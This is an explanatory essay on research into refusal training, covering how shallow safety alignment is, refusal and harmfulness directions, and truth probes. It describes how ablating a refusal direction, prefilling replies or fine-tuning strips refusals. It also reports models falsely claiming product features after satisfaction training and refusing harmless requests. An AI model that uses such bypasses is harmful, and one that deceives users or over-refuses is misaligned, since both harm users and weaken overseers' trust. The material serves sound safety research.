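# Does refusal training change what language models represent as true, or only what they say?

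## What would it mean for refusal training to change what a model represents as true?

Refusal training teaches a chat model to decline requests judged harmful. A model trained this way will usually answer a question about baking and decline a request for help with a poison. The training might leave the model's internal assessment of facts unchanged and block only the output. Or it might alter the assessment itself, so that the model no longer has the correct answer to give. Both possibilities produce the same refusal, and we need some terms to distinguish them.

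### How a chat model comes to refuse

A language model takes in text, split into short pieces called tokens, and computes a probability for every possible next token. Pretraining sets the model's weights, usually billions of numbers, by training it to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. The result is a base model, which continues text fluently but has no settled habit of answering questions or declining them. Post-training is all the training done after that. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes models that have had only supervised fine-tuning, which is further training on example conversations, from finished "instruct" models, which have gone through every stage of post-training.

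Refusal training typically has two steps. In the first, imitation, developers pair harmful requests with written refusals and adjust the model's weights to make such refusals probable. These examples often follow a template, which *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) describes as a boilerplate refusal followed by an explanation. In the second, preference training, people or a model standing in for them compare two replies to the same request, and training makes the preferred reply more likely. For a harmful request, that is normally the refusal. Both steps score only the model's text and don't specify what the model should compute to produce it. Refusal training could therefore change what the model represents as true, or only what it says.

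Researchers measure how much training has changed a model's outputs using the KL divergence, which quantifies how far one probability distribution departs from another. Suppose that before training, a model is equally likely to open its reply to some request with "Sure" or "Sorry", and that after training it opens with "Sorry" 90% of the time and "Sure" 10% of the time. The divergence of the new distribution from the old is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. It would be zero if the distribution had not changed.

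### Activations, directions and probes

Other tools examine the model's internal computation. At each layer and token position, a model computes an activation, which is a list of often thousands of numbers. Many properties of the text seem to vary along particular directions in the space of these lists. A common way to find such a direction is to subtract one average activation from another. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi, Obeso and colleagues averaged a model's activations over 128 harmful instructions and over 128 harmless ones, then took the difference.

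Suppose each activation has only two numbers. If the harmful average is (4, 1) and the harmless average is (1, 1), the difference is (3, 0), so the property varies along the first number. Ablation removes the part of an activation that lies along this direction, so (4, 5) becomes (0, 5). In general, for a direction **r** of length one, ablation replaces an activation **x** with **x** − (**r**·**x**)**r**. Steering instead adds the difference, which turns (1, 5) into (4, 5), and the experimenter checks whether the model's behaviour changes. When Arditi and colleagues steered one small model towards refusal and asked it for the health benefits of yoga, it declined on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

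A truth probe is a simple classifier that reads activations. Researchers run the model on statements already labelled true or false, fit the classifier to the resulting activations, and then test it on new statements. In the two-number example, a probe might multiply the first number by 2, subtract the second, and label any positive total "true". The activation (3, 1) would score 5, so the probe would label it "true".

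### Four questions about one statement

Developers could train a chat model to refuse arithmetic, much as researchers have trained models to refuse mathematics. Such a model would refuse to say whether the statement "17 × 6 = 102" is true.

Suppose a model has been trained to refuse to say that 17 × 6 = 102. The statement is true regardless of the model. Evidence that the model represents it as true would be that its activations on the statement resemble its activations on other true statements, and that its other outputs use the same fact, for instance when it budgets for 17 tickets at 6 dollars each. After this training, the model quite possibly judges the statement harmful to say, and it does not say it.

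*The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a test of honesty in language models, calls a model honest when its statements match its beliefs and accurate when its beliefs match the facts. A model's belief here is the answer it gives when nothing pressures it to lie, provided that its answers to related questions are consistent. *Alignment for Honesty* (2023) draws much the same line between honesty and truthfulness, where truthfulness means stating what is objectively the case. A model can therefore be honest but wrong, and *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) attributes one such case to an agent's inaccurate picture of the world, perhaps caused by too little training.

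Neither pair of terms covers harm, which varies independently of truth. A true statement can be harmless ("water boils at 100 °C at sea level") or dangerous (an accurate recipe for a nerve agent), and a false one can be nearly harmless ("cakes bake at 450 °F") or dangerous ("drinking bleach cures infections"). A model that declined every dangerous sentence would therefore decline some true ones and some false ones, and nobody could tell which were which from the refusals alone. Many refused requests, such as a request to write a threatening letter, are neither true nor false, so the question about truth applies only to the statements that a reply would contain.

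A model can also refuse a request that it does not represent as harmful. Chat models sometimes refuse harmless requests such as "How to kill the lights in my room?", which contains a word that also appears in violent requests. *Refuse without Refusal* attributes such errors to training that ties the stock refusal to surface wording as well as to intent. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, report that in three small open-weight models, the activations at the end of a wrongly refused request mostly resembled those for harmless requests.

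### Three hypotheses

The **gating hypothesis** is that refusal training blocks expression but leaves the model's internal assessment of content unchanged. The arithmetic model still computes 102, but something later in the computation makes it output an apology instead. Shrivastava and Holtzman (2025) take this view of instruction tuning in *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models*. They say it does not wholly eliminate harmful information but will "merely suppress its direct expression".

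On the **distortion hypothesis**, the training changes the assessment itself. To see what that would look like, it helps to have a case where training really does install a falsehood. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on 40,000 synthetic documents written as though some false claim were true, one such claim being that cakes are baked at 450 °F instead of 350 °F. They then applied truth probes fitted on unrelated general knowledge. Except for the most blatant falsehoods, the probes mostly classified the implanted claim as true and the fact it had displaced as false. Most implanted beliefs also survived instructions to distrust them and several rounds of argument with a second model. Yet even this was not a perfect counterfeit. When the team fitted stricter probes on a smaller model, searching for any direction that would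 expose the implants, these still picked out most of them and missed only the most plausible. (Slocum and colleagues caution that a detectable difference need not amount to disbelief.)

Refusal training can't instill a false belief about 17 × 6 the way the documents about cakes did, by repeating a falsehood thousands of times, because a refusal doesn't state a product. If refusal training does distort what the model represents, it seems more likely to weaken the model's representation of the right answer than to replace it with a wrong one. The mechanism for multiplication might decay because the training never uses it, or be damaged because it shares weights with whatever produces refusals. However, the explanations attached to refusals do contain claims, so a model trained on thousands of sentences about the dangers of arithmetic might come to represent arithmetic as dangerous while its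 ability to multiply stayed intact.

A **disposition shift** is a change in how readily a model asserts truths or falsehoods while its internal truth representation stays the same. In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) found something close to this in a shopping assistant whose training rewarded immediate user satisfaction, not refusal. When the assistant had no information on whether a product had the feature a customer wanted, it claimed that the product did in 20.9% of cases before the training and 84.5% after. When it had been told that the feature was missing or unsuitable, false claims rose from 11.8% to 67.9%.

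To find out whether the model had become confused, Liang and colleagues estimated its belief from the probabilities it gave to multiple-choice answers. They then calculated an index, one minus the absolute correlation between belief and claim, where 0 means claims follow belief closely and 1 means the two are uncorrelated. The index rose by 0.285. They concluded that the model had mostly stopped being committed to reporting the truth, more than it had lost track of it. But multiple-choice answers are themselves outputs, so the internal half of the definition rests on inference.

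In a second case, which involves arithmetic, researchers examined the models' activations as well as their outputs. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned eight base models on twelve sets of questions, several of which consisted of sums with a proposed answer. The models learned to label the statements correctly when the name Alice appeared in the prompt and to make systematic errors when the name was Bob. Probes fitted only on Alice's prompts still tracked the correct label in Bob's. The best method recovered 89% of the gap between untruthful and truthful performance.

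That supports the idea that fine-tuning can change a model's output without changing its knowledge, but the experiment's design made this result more likely. Every model still had to get Alice's answers right, so training kept the knowledge in use, which wouldn't happen with a model that refuses all arithmetic.

### What each hypothesis predicts

Three measurements bear on the choice. The first is a free answer, where we ask the model a question such as "What is 17 × 6?" and read its reply. The second is a forced choice, where the model must pick among given answers. Du and colleagues use prompts that end "This statement is:" and compare the probabilities of "TRUE" and "FALSE" as the next token. This comparison works even when the model is much more likely to refuse than to give either answer. If the arithmetic model puts 95% of its probability on an apology, 4% on "TRUE" and 1% on "FALSE",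 it still favours "TRUE" by four to one. The third is a truth probe.

Testing the last two requires both a true statement and a false one, such as "17 × 6 = 112", because a model that answers "TRUE" to everything would pass on the true statement alone.

| Hypothesis | Free answer | Forced choice on 102 and 112 | Truth probe on 102 and 112 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gating | Refusal | TRUE for 102, FALSE for 112, as before training | Separates them as before |
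| Distortion | Refusal; often a wrong product if an answer slips out | Verdicts no longer follow the arithmetic | Separates them poorly, or reverses them |
| Disposition shift | Refusal; an answer that slips out may be evasive, or may agree with a user who proposes 112 | As before, or tilted the same way for both | Separates them as before |

The forced-choice column needs the most careful interpretation, because a tilt and a loss of knowledge can both lower the score. Suppose that before training, the model gives "TRUE" a 95% share against "FALSE" for the correct product and a 5% share for the wrong one. If those shares fell to 60% and 1%, the model would have become reluctant to affirm things but would still tell the two products apart. If both shares became 50%, its verdicts would no longer distinguish them, and the probe would be needed to show whether anything else in the model did.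 The table allows two results for a disposition shift because the training may or may not affect forced-choice answers. In the shopping assistant, the multiple-choice readings did not follow the sales talk.

The probe column assumes that activations can hold a correct result that the output lacks, which is true at least for sums. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) tested an instruction-tuned Gemma model with two billion parameters on three-digit additions, using a set balanced between right and wrong answers. Probes on the late layers recovered the first digit of the correct sum more than 90% of the time.

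Sun and colleagues tested whether the probe was doing the addition itself. The two numbers to be added were already readable at the fifth layer, but the sum became readable only much deeper in the model, which a probe doing its own arithmetic would not explain. They still do not claim that the model holds a clean copy of the answer, and think it more likely that the probe sharpens partial, noisy information. The study also examined ordinary mistakes by a small model on sums it was free to answer, so it shows that the measurement is feasible but not what refusal training does.

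### Why a refusal cannot decide between them

The first column of the table barely varies because refusal is what the training rewarded. If the arithmetic model has a 98% chance of refusing under each hypothesis, then a refusal multiplies the odds between any two hypotheses by 0.98/0.98, which is 1, so even a thousand refusals would leave the odds unchanged.

In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) faced the same difficulty. They rewarded a model for acting on false facts in its prompt and not mentioning where the facts came from. After that training, the model's acting on the facts was poor evidence that it took them to be true, so they checked whether words such as "false" and "wrong" surfaced in its activations.

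The wording of a refusal is no more reliable as evidence of what a model represents as true. The steered model that called yoga dangerous had received an added vector but no new information about yoga. A model may also refuse because it lacks the answer, which *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) treats separately from refusing for safety reasons. In the same paper, models tuned first for safety refusals and then for knowledge refusals answered markedly fewer knowledge questions correctly, while models tuned in the opposite order showed no such drop. Even this drop is ambiguous, because the models could have lost knowledge or the refusal gate could have spread to questions it wasn't meant to block. The paper suggests something closer to the second explanation.

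The evidence therefore has to come mainly from forced choice and probes, although researchers disagree about how far a probe's output shows what a model believes. Both methods also need a measurement from before refusal training. The easiest approach is to compare a base model with its instruct version, but that comparison also includes the effects of everything else done in post-training. Any difference may have nothing to do with refusal, which is partly why *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis* fine-tuned its own refusing models.

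## How deep does refusal training go?

Researchers can compare a base model with its instruct version without a probe, by giving both models the same text and comparing the probabilities they assign to the next token. Such comparisons produced the claim that safety alignment (training that makes a model avoid harmful output, mostly by refusing) is "only a few tokens deep". If that training changes little beyond the first words of a reply, gating looks likely, because a model can assign a higher probability to "I cannot" without changing what it represents as true.

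### The opening of a refusal

The claim goes back to *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024), which studied two small open-weight base models, Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, and chat versions of each. The chat versions refused in very similar words. On a benchmark of 330 harmful requests, the Llama chat model opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time, and a Gemma model opened with "I am unable" 96.7% of the time. In *Decoding One Safety Trigger Token for Balancing Safety and Usability*, Gu, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave the same Llama chat model 50 harmful requests. All of its refusals began with "I", and 96% began with "I cannot fulfill".

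Qi and colleagues then tested how much of the safety came from those few words. They gave the base models the 330 requests, supplied the first words of each reply, and let the models write the rest. GPT-4 judged whether each reply was harmful.

| Opening supplied to the base model | Harmful replies, Llama-2-7B | Harmful replies, Gemma-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
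| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

The chat versions, with no opening supplied, gave harmful replies in 0% and 2.1% of cases. On this benchmark, a five-word opening made a base model about as safe as a fully post-trained model. Qi and colleagues attribute this to pretraining, where base models learn that text beginning with a refusal rarely goes on to comply.

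So a shortcut exists: training could get nearly all of the measured safety by making a few opening words more probable. To find out whether the developers' training had taken it, Qi and colleagues measured the per-token KL divergence. For each request *x* they had a harmful answer *y* that another model had written. They gave the chat model and the base model the request plus the first *k* − 1 tokens of that answer, and compared the two models' predictions for token *k*:

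KL( P_chat(· | *x*, *y*₁…*y*ₖ₋₁) ‖ P_base(· | *x*, *y*₁…*y*ₖ₋₁) )

In both model families, the chat model's predictions diverged from the base model's much more over the first few tokens of a harmful answer than over later ones, where the two looked much alike. The converse of the apology test also holds. A chat model is much more likely to produce harmful content when its reply has not opened with a refusal.

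Another experiment in the same paper intervened on the opening tokens. Fine-tuning the Llama chat model on a harmless task, summarising dialogues, raised its rate of harmful replies from 1.5% to 23.4%. Qi and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning with a strong penalty on changes to the first five tokens of a reply and a weak one on changes to the rest. The rate then rose only to 3.2%, and the model summarised almost as well. In the Gemma model, ordinary fine-tuning on this task barely affected refusals, so the penalty had little increase to prevent. For Llama at least, this is better evidence than the divergence curve alone, because it shows that keeping the opening stable is enough to preserve most refusals.

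### Why training stops at the opening

Qi and colleagues trace the shortcut to the training examples. In the imitation step, people write replies that refuse from the first word. Nobody naturally writes a reply that begins giving harmful instructions and then stops to refuse, so the model gets no examples of what to do in that position. In reinforcement learning from preferences, the reward depends on replies the model itself generates. Once the model reliably opens with a refusal, it almost never generates a harmful opening, so training doesn't penalize what would have followed one.

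In an extreme case, refusal training could prevent a harmful reply by changing only the probability of its first token. The probability of the whole reply is the probability of its first token multiplied by the probability of the rest given that token. If training lowers the first factor to 0 and leaves the second at 1, the product is 0. The model then never produces the reply on its own, but would still complete it if given the first token.

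Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, add an explanation based on how strongly training pushes on each token. In imitation training, the loss on a target token with probability *p* is −ln *p*, which produces a push of size 1 − *p* on the token's raw score, the number that the model converts into a probability. If a base model gives "I" a 2% chance of opening the reply, the push towards "I" is 0.98. If it already gives "request" a 95% chance after "I cannot fulfill your", the push towards "request" is only 0.05. Most of the learning would therefore happen at the start of the refusal.

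Lyu and colleagues' measurements on Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B partly fit this pattern. Across 256 harmful requests with paired replies, the probability the base models gave to the next word of a refusal climbed sharply after the first few positions and then levelled off. However, their proof assumes that this probability approaches 1, and they treat values around 0.5 as already high for ordinary prose. They therefore present the measurements as support for a softer version of the assumption. At 0.5 the training push is still half its maximum size, so training on the later words of a refusal must still change the model somewhat.

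Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, analyses training that penalises both harmful replies and departures from the base model. The expected harm at any point in a reply is the average harm of the finished reply, given the words so far. Young proves that a position contributes to learning only to the extent that the choice of token there changes the expected harm. Suppose the expected harm is 0.5 before the reply begins, falls to 0 if the first word is "Sorry", and rises to 1 if it is "Sure". If no later word can change the outcome, training gets no signal from any word after the first. Young calls the last position that still affects expected harm the harm horizon.

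On Young's account, a shallow result is the best solution to the training objective developers chose, so neither more data nor better optimisation would deepen it. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning*, attribute the same concentration on early tokens to incomplete training, because the learning signal weakens along the reply before training has fully changed the model's preferences. The two accounts differ mostly in the remedy, since developers have to change the objective if Young is right.

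Young's theorem covers where the learning signal comes from, but not the effects of an update. A language model uses the same weights at every position of a reply, so an update that makes "Sorry" more probable as the first word may also alter the prediction of the fiftieth. Young also concludes that later positions stay close to the base model, but this assumes that each position has its own parameters. The first word also depends on what the model has computed about the request, so training that acts on one token could affect layers far from the output.

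### Depth in the weights

In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-2 medium, an early model with 355 million parameters, to avoid toxic language and looked for the resulting changes inside it. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), a form of preference training that measures each text's probability relative to a frozen copy of the original model. The training data were 24,576 pairs of toxic and non-toxic continuations of ordinary sentences.

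Each layer of GPT-2 medium contains 4,096 neurons, each of which adds a fixed vector to the activation with a strength that depends on the input. Before the training, Lee and colleagues fitted a linear classifier that recognised toxic comments with 94% accuracy, then searched for neurons whose vectors pointed in a similar direction to the classifier's weight vector. Several of these vectors made insults and obscenities more probable as the next word.

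DPO cut the model's average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.208 but left the toxic vectors in place. Every set of weights had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its earlier version, where 1 would mean an identical direction. Small changes across many neurons added up to an offset that moved the activations out of the region where the toxic neurons switch on. When Lee and colleagues made seven of those neurons easier to switch on, the toxicity score rose back to 0.458. They suspect that the penalty for departing from the original model kept the changes small and widely spread.

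Training that bypasses a capability without removing it is close to what the gating hypothesis describes. But later work has corrected part of this account. *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (Yang, Sondej and colleagues, 2024) repeated the training on GPT-2 medium and on three larger models, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Mistral-7B, and the weights again barely moved. To isolate the toxic neurons' contribution, Yang and colleagues took each model as it was before this training and set only those neurons to their post-training activity levels. This reproduced between 2.5% and 24% of the reduction in toxicity. In Llama-3.1-8B, the full training lowered the toxicity score from 0.496 to 0.241, while adjusting just the 256 most toxic neurons lowered it to 0.488.

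The rest of the effect came from slight shifts across all the neurons. Somewhat more than half moved the activations away from toxicity and the others moved them towards it, leaving a modest net reduction in each layer. Adjusting all the neurons that contributed to the reduction, including many that promote the opposite of toxic language, lowered Llama's score to 0.278. In Mistral-7B, the same adjustment reduced toxicity more than DPO had.

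The toxic vectors do survive, but in the larger models training does more than add a small switch in front of untouched machinery. This matters for gating in two ways. Tiny changes to the weights were enough to halve a model's toxicity, so the small size of the changes cannot show that the model's assessment of facts stayed the same. And when a change involves every neuron, it could affect some that also help recall facts, a possibility neither study tests. Toxicity is also a matter of wording rather than truth, and none of these models was being trained to decline requests.

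### Training that reaches further into the reply

Qi and colleagues also tried to deepen the training. They prepared 256 harmful requests, each with a harmful answer and a refusal, and fine-tuned the Llama chat model to produce the refusal. The refusal came immediately in half of the cases and after 1 to 100 tokens of the harmful answer in the rest, where the model had to break off and decline. To preserve the model's general behaviour, they mixed in ordinary instructions paired with its own earlier replies.

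After this training, the model diverged from the base model much more at later tokens than it had before. Its general usefulness hardly fell. In a standard comparison with an older OpenAI model, a judge preferred the retrained model's replies 49.5% of the time, against 51.8% for the original chat model's. But that comparison measures how appealing replies to everyday instructions are, so it is weak evidence about factual accuracy on the topics the model was trained to refuse.

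Young's analysis gives a reason why such examples work. Penalizing the model whenever it fails to turn back towards a refusal creates a learning signal at every position, including those past the harm horizon. In Young's solution, a penalty of size β adds β to the log-odds of turning back. If the base model has a 1% chance of turning back at a given position, its log-odds are about −4.6. A penalty of 5 raises them to 0.4, which is a 60% chance. The formula has no term for whether the surrounding sentences are true.

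The added depth has limits. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) measured how often chat models stop partway through a harmful reply, and found that models with this kind of recovery training stopped less often as the reply grew longer. After 500 tokens, a Gemma-2-9B model with the training stopped in 47% to 61% of cases, depending on the set of requests, compared with at most 1.3% for the ordinary chat version. Recovery training helped, but it does not seem to have taught a general rule of stopping whenever the content is harmful. Zhang and colleagues saw the same decline in Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model, so it is not limited to small open-weight models.

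Another approach has the model write out its reasoning before it replies. In *SHALLOWDEFEND*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained two models with about 8 billion parameters to assess the user's intent, state a decision to comply or refuse, and only then answer. In one version, the reward depended on whether the stated decision matched the known nature of the conversation. The Llama model's share of safe replies in harmful conversations rose from 59.9% to 90.4%. Measured by per-token divergence, the effect of training was concentrated in the brief deliberation before the answer. Even before training, a model whose decision line read "REFUSE" always went on to reply safely, much as the base models did after an apology.

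This method comes closer than ordinary refusal training to making the model act on an assessment, because the model has to write one down. But the assessment concerns intent and harm, and the reward depends only on the final label, so a model could receive full reward with a mistaken account of the chemistry. The model's average score on six general tests, one of which covers common misconceptions, rose from 66.3 to 66.8, which suggests no broad loss of knowledge. Its refusals of harmless requests on one benchmark rose from 10.0% to 20.4%. Making refusal easier to trigger would produce both results.

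*SAVeR²* (2026) also trains models to reason about safety. It reports that the trained model's divergence from the base model stays high throughout responses to safety prompts and low on general ones. The paper interprets the high values as "a deep and persistent change in the model's reasoning process". That may be right, but a model that has learned to write a safety analysis would diverge from its base model at most positions because it writes a different kind of text, even if the base model already represented every fact in the analysis correctly.

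### Harm stays readable when the output ignores it

The experiments so far measure what models write or how their weights change. Zhang and colleagues also read activations during harmful replies. They collected about 30,000 harmful and harmless conversations and cut each reply to 500 tokens. Every 25 tokens, they inserted the assistant header, the fixed tokens that normally come just before a chat model's reply, and sampled the activations there. They then fitted a linear classifier to these activations to predict whether the conversation was harmful.

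For models from several families, the classifier exceeded 99.5% accuracy on held-out conversations. It also worked on other sets of harmful requests, including 2,500 tokens into a reply. This held even for a small DeepSeek model that often failed to refuse when the header reappeared. So while a chat model is writing harmful text, a classifier can still tell from its activations that the text is harmful. For harmfulness, this is the kind of gap between internal assessment and output that the gating hypothesis requires.

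However, classifiers that used the last token of the reply, with no header inserted, did noticeably worse than those that used the header. In the Llama model, the harmful and harmless activations at that last token also grew harder to separate as the reply went on. The assessment may therefore not be present in usable form while the model writes, and the header could prompt the model to compute it from the preceding text. Zhang and colleagues attribute the header's role to refusal training, where it sits between harmful requests and refusals. But the signal was also strong in a model that refuses poorly, so much of it may come from pretraining.

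The classifier learned to separate harmful from harmless text. It therefore detects something closer to a harmfulness direction than to the refusal direction, and neither direction represents truth.

### Can a change of belief hide in the divergence?

The low divergence in the later tokens makes gating more plausible than any version of distortion in which the model forgets what it refuses to say. Qi and colleagues measured the divergence on harmful answers, which are full of the content that refusal training is meant to withhold. If the training had erased that knowledge wholesale, the chat model's predictions for the names, quantities and steps in those answers should have drifted away from the base model's. The curves show no large drift.

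A selective distortion could still go unnoticed, because most words in an answer depend on grammar and topic rather than on a particular fact. Suppose the base model gives the correct figure a 90% chance and a wrong figure 10%, and refusal training reverses the two. The divergence at that token is 0.9 × ln 9 − 0.1 × ln 9, or about 1.76. The published curves, however, average over all the answers at each position. If one answer in twenty has such a figure as its sixtieth token, the average there rises by only 0.09. By comparison, an opening "I" that goes from 10% to 99% in every answer adds about 2.2 at the first position. The curve would therefore look shallow even though the model now favors the wrong figure.

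The opposite mistake is just as easy to make with models that have had deeper training. Suppose that before training, the arithmetic model is partway through a reply that reads "17 × 6 =" and gives "102" a probability of 98%, "112" a probability of 1%, and the start of a refusal 1%. Recovery training then raises the refusal to about 95% and cuts the other two to a twentieth of their former probabilities. The divergence is now very large, about 4.2, but 102 is still 98 times as likely as 112, so a forced choice between them would come out as before.

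The level of divergence late in a reply therefore can't establish whether training only gates what a model says or also distorts what it represents as true. Comparisons of truth probes in base and instruct models address that question more directly. Ordinary refusal training mostly adjusts the model at the start of a reply, before it has written any of the disputed content. Recovery training adjusts it in the middle of that content, where the activations presumably carry the facts that the next words depend on, so it has more opportunity to disturb how the model represents those facts. Fitting truth probes to the Llama chat model before and after the recovery training could test this, using true and false statements about the topics it had learned to break off from.

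## What is the internal refusal signal, and is it separate from judgements about the content?

A chat model processes the whole request before it outputs the first word of a reply, so whatever makes "I cannot" more probable than "Sure" must already be present in its activations. It might be a judgement about the content, such as that the request is dangerous, or something closer to a switch that determines how the reply begins. The gating hypothesis requires something like a switch, because a switch could block an answer without changing what the model represents about it.

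### A direction that turns refusal on and off

Arditi and colleagues looked for the signal in 13 open-weight chat models from five families, ranging from 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. At each layer and token position, they subtracted the average activation on harmless requests from the average on harmful ones, which produced many candidate vectors. They tested these on a separate set of requests and kept the one that best prevented refusals when removed and best caused them when added, while changing little else about the model's behaviour. The name "refusal direction" describes the vector's effect. Arditi and colleagues say its meaning remains unclear, and that it could represent "harm" or "danger" instead.

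When **r** is scaled to length one, the dot product **r**·**x** measures how far an activation **x** extends along the direction. Ablation sets this value to zero for both harmful and harmless requests. Steering with the unscaled **r** raises it by the usual gap between the two kinds of request, so a harmless request ends up with a value close to that of a typical harmful one.

Ablation stopped most refusals. In the Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters, it cut the refusal rate on harmful requests from 95% to 1%. Adding the direction made models refuse harmless requests. One Gemma model refused to list verbs in the present continuous on the grounds that doing so would be "illegal and unethical". Ablation barely changed most scores on general tests, but it caused a small, consistent drop on a test of truthfulness.

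The edited Llama model could still repeat a stock refusal sentence when Arditi and colleagues asked it to. This rules out the simplest explanation for why it stopped refusing harmful requests, which is that ablation makes phrases like "I cannot" unavailable. The team also gave the edited model a list of five requests and asked which it should accept. It rejected the same three as the original model, though its reasons were incoherent. This is only one example, but it suggests that a model can keep some ability to sort requests after losing the tendency to refuse them.

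**r** may combine refusal with judgements of harm, because the models refuse nearly all the harmful requests used to compute it and answer the harmless ones. Suppose the first number in an activation tracks harm and the second tracks refusal. If the harmful average is (3, 3) and the harmless average is (0, 0), then **r** is (3, 3), and ablating it turns (3, 3) into (0, 0). The model would lose both signals, and it might stop refusing because it no longer represented the request as harmful. To separate the two signals, researchers need harmful requests that the model answers or harmless ones that it refuses.

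### Requests on which harm and refusal disagree

Zhao and colleagues used two such groups, harmless requests that a model refuses (such as "How do I strangle options to maximise my money?") and harmful requests that it answers. They studied three chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters (Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2). In each, they read activations at the last token of the user's request and at the last of the template tokens between the request and the reply. The model has processed the full request by either position, so both activations can carry information about all of it. Zhao and colleagues compared the two positions because they had seen signs that refusal forms mainly in the template tokens.

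At each position they calculated the average activation for refused harmful requests and for answered harmless ones. They then scored each new activation **h** by which average it was closer to:

*s* = cos(**h**, average of refused harmful) − cos(**h**, average of answered harmless)

Here cos is the cosine similarity, the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It is 0 for perpendicular vectors. If an activation has a similarity of 0.6 to the refused harmful average and 0.4 to the answered harmless average, *s* is 0.2, so the request falls in the refused harmful group. The mismatched requests show whether harm or refusal determines the grouping.

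| Request | At the end of the request, most like | Just before the reply, most like |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless but refused | Answered harmless requests | Refused harmful requests |
| Harmful but answered | Refused harmful requests | Answered harmless requests |

Activations at the end of the request mostly grouped by whether the request was harmful, and those just before the reply mostly grouped by whether the model refused. In Llama 2, the second grouping appeared only in the later layers. A model can therefore refuse a harmless request without misjudging it as harmful, as we would expect if refusal were a separate step.

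The pattern in the table's averages was less consistent across individual requests. Zhao and colleagues also averaged *s* across layers at the end of each request and used its sign to classify the request as harmful or harmless. For wrongly refused harmless requests, this was correct 100% of the time in Llama 2, 78.5% in Llama 3 and 91.6% in Qwen2. For harmful requests that the models had answered, the figures were 93.9%, 59.3% and 54.6%. Chance is 50%, so the claim that models internally recognise the harmful requests they answer is well supported only in Llama 2. Some of those requests may also have been borderline, and a model that answered them may not have represented them as harmful, even though they were labelled harmful in the benchmark. The wrongly refused requests are therefore better evidence that the refusal signal is separate from judgements about the content.

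The harmfulness signal also carried more information about the subject of a request than the refusal signal did. In Qwen2, the harmfulness direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine similarity of 0.6 with the directions for other kinds of harm, compared with 0.89 for the corresponding refusal directions. The model's activations therefore differ more by type of harm at the end of the request than they do just before a refusal begins.

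Zhao and colleagues then fine-tuned models to accept harmful requests and found that the harmfulness scores of new harmful requests hardly changed. They suggest that such fine-tuning mainly affects the surface of a model's responses. However, the refusal representation was similarly stable, even though the models now accepted requests they used to refuse. A representation can evidently persist after it stops controlling the output, so its persistence is weak evidence about what the model will do. Some methods of bypassing refusals lowered the refusal score and left the harmfulness score high, while others sometimes lowered both.

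### Does changing one signal change the other?

Detecting a signal in a model's activations does not show that the model uses it. Zhao and colleagues therefore calculated a harmfulness direction from activations at the end of the request and a refusal direction from activations just before the reply, and steered models with each. Llama 3 refused up to 94% of harmless requests when the harmfulness direction was added, and up to 100% when the refusal direction was added. The harmfulness direction was much less effective in the other two models. Zhao and colleagues speculate that models use the harmfulness signal to arrive at a refusal, but that the signal is not always sufficient.

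The two directions had a low average cosine similarity in Llama 2, about 0.1. For comparison, activations on new requests had an average similarity to the refusal direction of 0.57 when the model refused and −0.14 when it accepted.

Because steering along either direction can produce a refusal, the team needed a task in which the two would produce different answers. After each request, they asked the model whether the request could cause harm, and it had to reply "Certainly" if so and "No" if not. If steering makes the model represent a harmless request as harmful, its answer should change from "No" to "Certainly", whereas steering towards refusal should favour "No".

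In Qwen2, adding the harmfulness direction to harmless requests moved the replies from "No" towards "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left them at "No". On harmful requests, subtracting the harmfulness direction produced "No", but subtracting the refusal direction did not. The other models gave similar results.

The result for the harmfulness direction is convincing. The same vector that can make a model decline an ordinary request made it answer in the affirmative here, so it can't merely be promoting refusal words. The result for the refusal direction is harder to interpret. "No" is the correct answer for a harmless request, but a push towards refusal would also favour it, so we would see "No" whether or not the model's judgement had changed. Subtracting the refusal direction from harmless requests tended to produce "Certainly", probably because the direction shifts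 the choice between affirmative and negative words. It is less likely that weakening refusal made the harmless requests seem dangerous, which is what the answer would literally mean. A shift in word choice would fit Zhao and colleagues' view that the direction mainly encodes surface cues, but it would also mean the task can't show that the judgement stayed intact.

Later work has reproduced the separation between harmfulness and refusal signals more reliably than the effects of steering. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) found separate signals in GPT-OSS, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, with a cosine similarity of 0.16. In a Qwen2.5 model with 14 billion parameters, adding the harmfulness direction flipped 33% of judgements. In Llama-3.1-8B, an initial effect of 23% disappeared when the experiment added a control that steered in a random direction of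 equal size. The harmfulness direction then flipped no judgements and pushed replies towards "safe". Across four models, the paper found that refusal depended on harm in two, though only one of those results was causal. In a third, refusal tracked moral content more broadly, and the result for the fourth was unclear.

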